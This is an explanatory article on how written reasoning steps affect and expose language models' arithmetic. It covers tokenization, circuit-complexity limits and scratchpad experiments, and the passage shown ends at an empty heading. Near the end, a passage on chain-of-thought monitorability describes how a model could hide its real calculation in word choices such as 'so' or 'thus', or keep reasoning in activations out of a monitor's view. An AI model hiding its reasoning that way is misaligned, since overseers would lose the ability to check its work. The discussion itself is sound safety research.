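# Written reasoning steps as a check on neural networks' arithmetic

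## How language models do arithmetic and what a scratchpad adds

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given "347 × 28 =", it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a small program picks one. The network has no built-in calculator, so if it produces 9716, it does so with the same operations it uses to continue a recipe. A model can also write intermediate results first: 347 × 8 = 2776, 347 × 20 = 6940, and 2776 + 6940 = 9716. Since 2021, researchers have proposed such written steps to make a network's arithmetic more reliable and, because anyone can redo the steps, easier to check.

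### Tokens and forward passes

Before the network receives any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, word fragments, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For GPT-3, a 2020 model, a statistical procedure built this vocabulary from frequent strings. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the resulting treatment of numbers as haphazard, because a number like 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. Developers have since adopted various regular schemes. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

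How the tokenizer groups digits affects accuracy. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, such as 8302080 + 3529456. The tokenizer groups digits from the left, so the two numbers become 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, while their sum becomes 118, 315, 36. The groups in the answer don't line up with those in the question. Commas (8,302,080) make the tokenizer group from the right, so the groups line up. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so familiarity with commas in large numbers is unlikely to explain the gain. The models, both March 2023 versions, gave their answers without written steps, so large networks could already do a good deal of addition that way.

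Inside the network, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers without reference to the quantity the token stands for. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a model can therefore learn how 153 differs from 154 only from the texts in which the two occur.

The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text, using the output of the layer below at that position and at earlier ones. The top layer's activations at the last position determine the probabilities for the next token. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Software appends the token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the network produces a stop symbol. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) illustrates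 the loop with 3 + (2 − 1) × 5. One model outputs 8 directly. Another outputs 3 + 1 × 5, then 3 + 5, then 8, and each expression becomes part of the input for the next.

Information moves only upward through a network's layers during a pass. In a network with L layers, according to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), it can travel at most L steps before the pass ends. A result that forms in an upper layer can return to a lower one for further work only if the model writes it as a token, which the next pass takes in at the bottom. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore describe the written text as a working memory. This restriction applies to the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A design that fed activations back into lower layers could carry out long calculations without writing them down, which is why *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain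 of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure of how long a chain of computation an architecture allows without written text.

### 29 + 57, with and without written steps

When a model with one token per digit answers 29 + 57 directly, it outputs the 8 in 86 first. To do this, it has to add 2 and 5 and include the carry from 9 + 7, all in one forward pass. It outputs the units digit last, whereas a schoolchild would work that digit out first.

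A model that writes the first digit of a sum first must already have accounted for any carries that affect it. This is easy with two-digit numbers but can be harder with longer ones. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 99999, but 44445 + 55555 is 100000, so changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the answer. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) and *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) both point to this conflict between the order of writing and the order of carrying. One remedy is to train on reversed digits, so that the model writes 68 for 86 and carries in the same direction as it writes. Multiplication is harder still. Its carries can be much larger than one and can span several columns, which *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) offers as a reason why multiplication remains brittle even in frontier models when addition does not.

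In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write out the method taught in school instead. Their text for this sum is below, with spaces that keep each digit in its own token.

| Text the model writes | What the line records |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | The problem, with the carry at 0 |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 joins the answer and the carry becomes 1 |
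| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, with nothing left to carry |
| `0 8 6` | The last carry, placed in front of the digits |
| `8 6` | The answer |

The pass that produces the 8 now has the 2, the 5 and the carry in the line just above. Each pass only has to add two digits and a carry, or copy something. This takes more than twenty tokens instead of two. The carry is now written in the text, where later passes can use it and a reader can check it, whereas any carry in the direct answer existed only in the activations.

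The network can use the carry it has just written, but the original digits are still in the text, and nothing in the architecture stops it from ignoring the carry and working out the 8 from those digits.

### Names for the parts

A *trace* is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A *scratchpad* is a trace in a fixed format that the model was trained or shown how to write, usually the steps of a known algorithm. A *chain of thought* is a trace in ordinary language. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name and obtained such traces by putting worked solutions in the prompt. A *reasoning model* learns to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and the ones that earn a reward become more likely.

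The *training distribution* is the range and mix of problems that the training examples come from. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) problem differs from those problems in some stated way, such as having more digits, more steps, a new combination of operations or a new format. Nye and colleagues trained on numbers of one to eight digits and tested on numbers of nine and ten digits. This tests *length generalisation*, the ability to solve problems longer than any in training.

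Researchers have to state how the test problems differ from those in training, because a model's familiarity with a kind of problem changes what a right answer shows. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has met three problems of one kind with a model that has met 10,000. The first may have to work out the next problem, while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern. Researchers know which case applies to a small network they trained themselves, but they often have to guess with a commercial model because outsiders cannot inspect its training text.

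### Right answer, valid trace, faithful trace

Suppose a model fills in the scratchpad for 29 + 57, records a carry of 0 after adding 9 and 7, and then writes 8 in the tens column. A trace is *valid* when every step is correct given the steps before it. This trace is invalid even though the answer, 86, is right, because the carry should be 1 and 2 + 5 + 0 is 7, not 8.

A trace is *faithful* when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose every line is correct, but the model's activations had already fixed the answer at 86 before it wrote the first line, and it would have answered 86 whatever the lines said. That trace is valid but not faithful, because the answer didn't depend on the written steps. A faithful trace can also contain mistakes. If a model writes a carry of 0, uses it and answers 76, the trace is faithful because it shows the incorrect calculation that produced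 the answer.

People often treat a right answer as a sign that the written reasoning is sound, and on familiar problems that may be reasonable. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led the model LaMDA to correct answers on school word problems, and found 48 of them logically and mathematically correct. The other two had reached the right answer by coincidence.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of valid reasoning when the problem is unfamiliar. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems with at most 15 operations, using only valid reasoning traces. Because a program generated the problems, another program could check every step. Within the training range, correct answers and valid traces almost always occurred together. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers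 came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had no arithmetic errors, so recomputing the sums would not have exposed them. They failed because a step used the wrong quantities, as when two quantities both equal 21 and the step uses the one that the problem does not call for.

Puduppully and colleagues say that their experiments do not measure faithfulness, and reading a model's written steps cannot measure it either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithful explanations, which match the model's process, from plausible ones, which merely convince a human reader. They argued that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The activations are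 the complete record of that process, but Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, likens a printout of them to a stack of paper that nobody could read. Nwadike and colleagues recommend a practical alternative, which is to alter the written steps. A researcher can change the written carry from 1 to 0, let the model continue, and see whether 86 becomes 76. If it stays at 86, the model probably did not use the written carry. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected faithfulness to come in degrees, and asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

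### From program execution to reasoning models

Early work trained networks to give answers without writing out intermediate steps. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer, to read short Python programs one character at a time and output the number each program would print. One program starts with 8584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567, and the network had to output 25011 directly. The network reached 99% accuracy on adding two nine-digit numbers, but this figure overstates its ability because Zaremba and Sutskever supplied the correct preceding digits when scoring each digit, so an early mistake could not affect later ones.

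In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network on execution traces, which record each action in the school method of addition. They gave it a "scratch pad", a grid with rows for the two numbers, the carries and the output. The network received only the digits under four pointers and issued commands to move a pointer or write a digit. After training on additions of up to 20 digits, it made no errors at any length they tried, up to 3,000 digits. This was partly due to the grid, which held the carries in place and put the right digits in front of the network. A different type of network without the grid could add numbers of just over 2,000 digits when it received the digits reversed and lined up in pairs, but a network of that type could not add 20-digit numbers in the plain format. The method also generalized less well to sorting. After training on lists of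 up to 20 numbers, the network began to fail at around 60, where its pointers swept the list in the wrong number of steps.

Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, moved the steps into ordinary language. They collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions and trained a model to produce the solution before choosing an option. It chose correctly 36.4% of the time, against about 20% for the baselines, which is what guessing among five options yields. They called the written solution a "more faithful representation" of the steps because the answer followed from it. Writing the solution before the answer would not justify that description by itself, but it was better supported here than in most later work because the model generated instructions, and fixed functions for operations such as addition and division computed the numbers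 in the text.

The scratchpads of 2021 replaced pointers and fixed functions with an ordinary transformer writing plain text. A year later Wei and colleagues showed that very large models could write out reasoning steps without special training if the prompt included a few worked examples. They called this chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, which learned to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning.

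The 2021 models learned to copy correct steps. Puduppully and colleagues note that in prominent published recipes for training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, such as the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depends on the final answer and the output format. The content of the steps is not directly rewarded, so such training favours traces that help the model reach the right answer, whether or not each line is correct. Some providers, including OpenAI, also hide the full trace from users, according to Tekofsky, so outsiders cannot recompute the hidden steps.

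### Why arithmetic is the test case

Each intermediate value in a long addition has one correct answer, which a few lines of code can compute, so a model's written steps can be graded line by line. Few other chains of thought can be graded this way. Two lawyers, for example, may disagree about whether one sentence of a legal argument follows from the last. New addition problems are also easy to find. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) puts the number of distinct five-digit additions at 10 billion, and each digit added to both numbers multiplies that count by a hundred. A tester can therefore draw problems that were almost certainly not in the model's training data.

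Researchers can vary the difficulty of arithmetic problems by changing the number of digits, and Zaremba and Sutskever were already doing this in 2014. Digit count is only a rough measure of difficulty, because what is hard for a person may not be hard for a network. Singh and Strouse found no clear tendency for GPT-3.5's accuracy to fall as the number of carries rose, but it did fall when the sum had more digits than either of the numbers added. With digits grouped into tokens from the left, as is usual, accuracy on those problems dropped to 8.25%. The errors followed a pattern in which the first three digits, which make up the first token of the answer, were right and the fourth was wrong.

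## Why written steps might make arithmetic more reliable and easier to check

The case for written steps combines four claims:

1. Writing lets a model do more computation in sequence than one forward pass allows.
2. Writing a value as a token fixes it, so small errors in the activations do not build up.
3. A person or a program can check each written step by itself.
4. The model computes its answer from the written steps, so checking the steps checks the computation.

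Nye and colleagues made versions of the first three claims in 2021. They also found that scratchpads helped them spot common errors, which they could then correct by revising the format. The fourth claim, which would make a readable calculation evidence about the model, doesn't follow from the other three. A model can benefit from the extra computation, write exact values and produce steps that all pass a check, and still get its answer by a different method.

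### More computation in sequence

A transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, whether the problem is 2 + 2 or a page-long bracketed expression. Writing more tokens gives it more total computation and lets it do more operations in sequence, each using the result of an earlier one. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, argue that direct answers lack this sequential computation. A thousand people can add a thousand pairs of numbers in the time one person needs to add one pair, but they are much less help with ((7 − 2) × 3 + 4) × 6, where each operation needs the previous result.

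Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that operate on bits. One gate might output 1 if all its inputs are 1, and another might output 1 if any of them is. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly the number of rounds it needs when gates run in parallel wherever possible.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, which lets the circuit count. In the class NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the number of rounds can grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in a knockout tournament, where 1,024 players need ten rounds and 2,048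 need eleven. NC¹ includes every problem in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that it also includes problems outside TC⁰.

A forward pass resembles a TC⁰ circuit because its number of layers is fixed. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs, including Merrill and Sabharwal's own, that a transformer answering directly can solve only problems in TC⁰. Those proofs assume limited precision, meaning that the number of bits used for each value inside the network grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Feng and colleagues consider this realistic, since real networks use 16- or 32-bit numbers on inputs of thousands of tokens.

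### Which arithmetic needs written steps

A circuit can work out all the carries in an addition at once, even though the school method makes addition look sequential by passing carries from right to left. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. In 44445 + 55555, the units column adds up to 10 and every other column to 9, so every column to the left of the units receives a carry. Three layers of gates are enough for numbers of any length, though longer numbers need more gates in those layers. The first layer can add up each column, the second can test every stretch between two columns, and the third can combine the results.

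Multiplication requires adding many partial products, which the counting gates help with. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that TC⁰ covers integer multiplication, division and sorting. The TC⁰ limit therefore gives no reason to think that 347 × 28, or a much longer product, requires written steps.

That does not prove that a transformer can multiply in one pass, because TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what a pass can do. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists as a conjecture that transformers cannot solve some TC⁰ problems. If the network uses a constant number of bits of precision and rounds after every operation, a pass falls within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the counting gates. AC⁰ circuits can add two numbers of any length, but theorists proved in the 1980s that they cannot multiply them. Even when suitable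 weights exist, training may not find them.

For nested expressions, however, Feng and colleagues proved a limit on what transformers can answer directly, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. They simplified the numbers by working modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2, and there are only seven numbers, so each can have its own token and there are no carries between digits. The remaining difficulty is the brackets and the order of operations. They showed that for any fixed number of layers, and a width that grows as any fixed power of the input length, there is some length at which no such transformer can answer every expression directly.

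The proof converts a problem known to be among the hardest in NC¹ into arithmetic. Logical formulas, for example, can be converted this way. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then x × y is 1 only when both x and y are true, and 1 − x is 1 only when x is false. Any formula built from "and" and "not" therefore becomes an arithmetic expression with the same nesting. A shallow circuit that could evaluate every such expression could also evaluate every logical formula, and therefore solve every problem in NC¹.

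A network that writes out its steps can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any given length with five layers and a fixed width, although its weights may have to take larger values as the length grows. On each line, it carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Feng and colleagues built this network by hand. Its attention heads find and copy the right earlier token, and the other parts of each layer look up the result of a single operation. With written steps, four layers are also enough to solve systems of linear equations by eliminating one variable at a time. Because each output returns to the network as input, the effective depth grows with the length of the written steps.

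Their experiments also favored written steps. After training on a million examples per task, three-layer models that wrote their steps were nearly perfect on expressions with four to six operations and on equations with three to five variables. These models' accuracy on the arithmetic task stayed above 95% even when 30% of the training examples had a missing step and a wrong token. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60% across the tasks, even with more layers. These results don't confirm the theorem, which guarantees failure only at some unspecified length, possibly far beyond six operations. The direct models may have failed to learn a method that their layers could have carried out. They also had less to learn from, because they were scored during training only on the answer, while the other models were scored on every token of every step.

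### How much a longer trace adds

Merrill and Sabharwal studied how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. Their results for an input of length n are as follows.

| Written steps allowed | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
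| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading of the input, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

They knew of no specific problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help. *Ceiling of a Task* also shows that any fixed number of forward passes still amounts to a shallow circuit. A trace that always has five steps doesn't escape the limit, because the length has to grow with the problem. Nwadike and colleagues therefore object to studies that give every problem the same number of steps.

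The lower rows of the table rely on a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. The next step depends on the symbol in the current square, so an attention head searches the earlier tokens for the last one that changed that square. The construction uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling activations. It proves that suitable networks exist, but doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce one.

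Part of this result needs no unproved assumption. A forward pass over n tokens takes roughly n² operations, and a classical theorem guarantees that some problems take more, such as n³. A transformer can solve those problems too if it writes enough steps, so long traces do extend what a fixed network can compute. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even raising the number of steps from r to r^1.01 lets a transformer solve new problems. But adding, multiplying and evaluating an expression don't require n³ operations. For these tasks, the case for written steps depends on some operations having to be done in order, so at realistic precision it depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

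At constant precision, theorists don't need the conjecture, because they have already proved that AC⁰ is weaker than NC¹. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) works in this setting and includes tests on four arithmetic problems. Transformers succeeded on the three inherently serial problems only with a chain of thought.

The conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ appears to have still been open in late November 2026, although AI systems had settled many old problems in complexity theory that year. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from a single OpenAI release in October, and none of them separates the two classes. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP*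 (2026), judged that the proof offers no technique for separating traditional complexity classes and that P versus NP remained far out of reach. A day later, after further proofs had appeared, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Since experts disagree this much about the field's most famous problem, the TC⁰ question could also be settled soon. If the two classes were proved equal, the theorem on nested expressions would no longer apply, though written steps could still make a method easier to learn.

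### Exact values and whole mistakes

Inside the network, a carry is a pattern of activations that can be slightly inaccurate. In designs that feed activations from one step into the next, such as the Neural Turing Machine of 2014, small deviations can grow as the calculation continues. A written carry has no such deviations because the software picks a single token for it. If the network gives a carry of 1 a probability of 93% and a carry of 0 a probability of 7%, and the software picks 1, the next pass receives exactly the same embedding as it would have if the probability had been 100%. Digital circuits similarly restore a weak voltage to a full 0 or 1.

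Rounding helps only if it gives the right value. If the software picks 0, the next pass receives an exact but wrong carry, and the token doesn't show that the network was uncertain. Errors can therefore still accumulate. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a model will complete 500 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, solutions to five-variable equations ran to roughly 500 tokens. To get 99% of those solutions entirely right, a model could make at most about one error per 50,000 tokens. Their small models came close to perfect accuracy on such problems, so very low error rates are possible, at least on problems like those in training.

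Nye and colleagues said that one aim of their design was to reduce small errors. But after a transformer writes an exact value for a carry, later passes can still attend to activations at earlier positions, including the slightly inaccurate ones that produced it, so the model doesn't have to rely on the written value.

### Checking one step at a time

When a model reduces 3 + (2 − 1) × 5 to 3 + 1 × 5, a reader only has to confirm that 2 − 1 is 1 and that the rest of the line is unchanged. A short program can do the same without any knowledge of the network.

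A checker can take the lines in any order, or give each one to a different person, even though the model has to write them in sequence because each depends on the last. A long calculation may therefore need only one round of simultaneous checks. This advantage depends on small steps, because if the model goes straight from the problem to the answer, the checker has to redo the whole calculation.

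If every step is correct and the last line is the answer, the answer is correct no matter how the model found it. Checking every step is therefore enough to verify a single sum. The model's actual method matters for predicting whether it will get the next sum right, or for learning from the written steps why it made a mistake.

### Whether the answer comes from the steps

A chain of thought can be the window into a model's behaviour that Wei and colleagues hoped for in 2022 only if the fourth claim holds and the answer depends on the written steps. That claim can fail even for 29 + 57, if a model writes a correct scratchpad and then gets its answer by adding the original digits again. The model has run many more forward passes than a direct answer would need, the values it wrote are exact, and every line passes a check, but its answer does not depend on what it wrote.

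The model's twenty tokens of correct working are a chain of thought if the term covers any reasoning-like text between a question and its answer, but not if it covers only text that helps to produce the answer. People who want to oversee a model by reading its reasoning need text that helps to produce the answer, but by reading they can recognize only that it looks like reasoning.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer must write out steps to solve sufficiently hard problems. Their premise is that the network has a fixed number of layers between one token and the next, so a calculation too long for those layers can continue only through written tokens. For example, suppose a network has 100 layers and each operation takes one layer. A calculation that needs 1,000 operations strictly in sequence would then have to pass through written tokens at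 least nine times. The premise fails for looped networks and other designs that send activations back through the layers without writing anything.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might write out its reasoning. It may be unable to solve the problem otherwise, or it may tend to write out steps even when it could manage without them. They consider the tendency less dependable. For example, training that penalizes long traces could weaken it, as could a model's awareness that someone is monitoring its reasoning.

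If a model needs to write steps to solve a problem, the text must contain information the model uses, but a reader may not be able to tell what that information is. *Ceiling of a Task* illustrates this with a problem in which the model combines a long series of rearrangements of five objects. There are 60 possible results, and shallow circuits can do no better than guess among them. If someone replaces the trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content, any transformer, however it was trained, also does no better than guessing once the series is long enough. At realistic precision, this conclusion again requires TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, because the rearrangement problem is one of the hardest in NC¹. The theorem shows that the answer depends on the trace, but the trace need not be faithful or readable.

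A model could in principle write correct arithmetic while encoding its real calculation in whether each line starts with "so" or "thus". Someone checking the numbers would find no errors, and changing a number would not affect the answer. Korbak and colleagues consider such codes possible but think current models use written language much as people do, because they learned it from human text. This is an empirical judgement about trained models, and the architecture does not force them to use language this way. Korbak and colleagues also warn that the written steps can contain some of the reasoning while the rest stays in the model's activations.

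The argument that a model needs written steps is strongest for long, deeply nested expressions and weak for the sums and products people usually use to demonstrate written working. The TC⁰ limit doesn't rule out adding or multiplying two numbers in a single pass, so a model that writes out partial products for 347 × 28 may do so only because it tends to, not because it needs them. Experiments on that model would be needed to determine whether it used them.

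## Choosing what the trace records

A model can write out its arithmetic in more or less detail. A trace for 29 + 57 could record only the carry, or it could record every digit the model reads and every sum it forms. The choice affects how many examples the model needs, how often it gets the right answer, how much it has to write, and what a reader can check.

### The scratchpads of 2021

Nye and colleagues used a terse scratchpad format that records the state of the calculation after each column but not the arithmetic in between. For 29 + 57, the line after the units column is `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1`, which gives the remaining digits, the answer so far and the new carry. It omits 9 + 7 = 16, so the model must do that sum in its activations, and a reader must redo it from the line above.

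Nye and colleagues tested this format on transformers with 2 million to 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models had already learned to continue web pages and dialogue. The researchers fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on 100,000 additions of numbers with one to eight digits. Some models learned to write the scratchpad and others to answer directly. On 10,000 test problems of the same lengths, scratchpad models above a certain size could do the task, while direct-answer models failed even at a billion parameters. On numbers with nine and ten digits, the direct-answer models failed completely, and the scratchpad models improved steadily with size.

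The scratchpad models were also trained on more text, which could have explained their advantage. To test this, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use the scratchpad and trained them to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never been trained on scratchpads. Apparently, training on worked steps was not enough, and the models had to write the steps when they answered.

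The same work includes experiments with coarser steps on other tasks. In the table, "few-shot" means the prompt contained three or four worked examples and the model had no further training.

| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, few-shot | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Artificial Python programs, few-shot | 11% | 26.5% |
| Artificial Python programs, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |
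| Human-written Python programs, 374 training tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| The same, with 17,000 more training programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |

For polynomials, each line of the scratchpad gave the value of one term. To evaluate −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the model wrote −7, 7 and 5, then the total, 5. With x as large as 10 and powers up to x³, a single line could require several multiplications that the model did not write down. The scratchpad helped, but even the fine-tuned model got about half of the problems wrong.

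For Python, the trace alternated between a line of code and the values of all the variables at that point. A Python interpreter can produce such traces for any program, so nobody has to design the steps by hand for each new task. The few-shot score of 26.5% depends on a change in the marking rule. The format required the model to label the final value `output`, but three examples had not taught it to do so, and it kept using `v0`, the variable's name inside the program. Its score would have been roughly zero under the original rule, so Nye and colleagues marked the value of `v0` instead. The 26.5% therefore measures how often the model could do the calculation, regardless of the label.

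When training data was scarce, the model that answered directly solved more tasks on human-written programs than the scratchpad model, which wrote out a trace first. A task counted as solved only if the model got all three test inputs right. On single inputs, the scratchpad model was slightly ahead, at 24.6% against 22.0%. Nye and colleagues then had a model write 17,000 more programs and used the interpreter to trace them. Adding these to the training data more than tripled the share of tasks the scratchpad model solved and halved the direct model's share. With still more traces and single-line examples, the scratchpad model solved 26.6% of tasks.

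More training data also made the traces more accurate. With the small training set, the scratchpad model gave the right output for 24.6% of inputs, but only 6.7% of its traces matched the program's execution throughout. With the most data, the figures were 46.0% and 41.9%. A model that has only partly learned a trace format can therefore produce a fair number of right answers with incorrect traces.

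### Which digit to write first

Having a model write the answer backwards can help it with carries even without a trace. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that each digit then depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry from the column before.

The reversed answer doesn't contain the carry, but the model can work it out from the column it has just finished. If the two digits in that column add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. If they add up to 9, there is a carry only if the column received one itself. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) points out that the answer digit shows which happened, because a 0 means a carry and a 9 means none. In 44445 + 55555, once the model has written a 0 under 4 + 5, it can determine that the next column receives a carry without tracing it back to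 the units.

Lee and colleagues trained transformers with 10.6 million parameters from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. When the answer's digits were in the usual order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. When the digits were reversed, the models went from failing to adding perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

They also replaced the first two digits of an answer with random wrong ones and checked the next digit the model wrote. The reversed model got it exactly right 81% of the time and was never off by more than 1, as expected if it adds the two digits in the column correctly but sometimes has the wrong carry. The model that wrote digits in the usual order was exactly right only 50% of the time.

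Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, got the opposite result with sums of four numbers. Their model, which was the same size and trained on a million examples, learned faster with answers in the usual order. Even models trained on reversed answers learned the highest digit first, although they wrote it last. The three lower digits come earlier in a reversed answer and do not depend on the highest one. But when Zhao and colleagues removed the training signal for the highest digit from a reversed model, its error rate on the lower three stayed near 90%, the same as guessing.

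They suggest that models first learn the strongest statistical link in the data, which here connects the leading digits of the numbers with the leading digit of the sum. Writing the lowest digit first reduces the information each digit requires, but it doesn't determine what the model learns first. In these experiments, place-value scratchpads changed the course of learning but didn't produce the low-to-high order of the school method. The two studies differ in how many numbers the models added and how much data they had, so reversed order seems worth testing on the task at hand. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues found it "not particularly effective".

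### One sum at two levels of detail

Lee and colleagues also compared a terse scratchpad with a detailed one. The table shows both for 458 + 367. `A` stands for the answer digits and `C` for the carry.

| Step | Terse | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | | `[4,5,8] has 3 digits.` `[3,6,7] has 3 digits.` |
| Units | `A->5 , C->1` | `[4,5,8] + [3,6,7] , A=[] , C=0 , 8+7+0=15 , A->5 , C->1` |
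| Tens | `A->2 , C->1` | `[4,5] + [3,6] , A=[5] , C=1 , 5+6+1=12 , A->2 , C->1` |
| Hundreds | `A->8 , C->0` | `[4] + [3] , A=[2,5] , C=1 , 4+3+1=8 , A->8 , C->0` |
| Finish | `825` | `[] + [] , A=[8,2,5] , C=0 , END` `8 2 5` |

A reader can check every column in either trace, but the terse one takes more work. To check its tens line, a reader has to find the 5 and the 6 in the problem, take the carry from the line above and do the addition. The detailed line shows the digits, the carry and the addition in one place.

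The detailed format makes errors much easier to diagnose. Suppose the model forgets the carry in the tens column. The terse line becomes `A->1 , C->1`. It would look the same if the model had misread the 6 as a 5, or if it had read the digits and carry correctly but added incorrectly. In the detailed format, the three mistakes appear as 5+6+0=11, 5+5+1=11 and 5+6+1=11.

The extra text also gives a reader more to check, because the model may copy the remaining digits or the partial answer incorrectly from one line to the next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a plain-language format between these two. Its line for the tens column would be "Tens: 5 + 6 + carry 1 = 12; write 2 and carry 1." It shows the digits, the sum and both carries, so a reader could tell the three mistakes apart without the rest of the problem being restated.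 The study was designed to change the incoming carry while leaving everything else alone, which is only possible if the carry has a fixed place in the text.

### What more detail buys and costs

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of detail on GPT-3 and on their small models, which used one token per character. The GPT-3 columns show the accuracy of Davinci, the largest of the three versions they tried, after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

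| Format | Tokens per three-digit addition | Examples a small model needed to add perfectly | GPT-3, addition | GPT-3, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the usual order | 13 | Never did | 34% | 84.8% |
| Reversed answer | 15 | More than 4,000 | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Terse scratchpad | 64 | 2,000 | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Detailed scratchpad | 281 | 1,000 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The small models learned addition from the fewest examples, but the most text, when trained on detailed traces. Multiplying the number of examples by the tokens per example gives roughly 60,000 training tokens for reversed answers, 128,000 for terse scratchpads and 281,000 for detailed ones. A model trained on detailed traces also generates more text every time someone uses it. A detailed trace with its answer takes 258 tokens on average, a terse one takes 41, and an answer in the usual order takes 5.

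Compared with no trace, the terse scratchpad raised GPT-3's accuracy on addition but cut its accuracy on subtraction from 84.8% to 15.4%. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had to unlearn the ordinary notation from its earlier training. But the detailed scratchpad was just as unfamiliar and still reached 99.5%, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

These gains in accuracy matter less when a model can already do the sum directly, as GPT-4 usually could with long additions in 2023. In that case, the reason to ask for detail is that someone wants to read it.

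### Making each step easy enough

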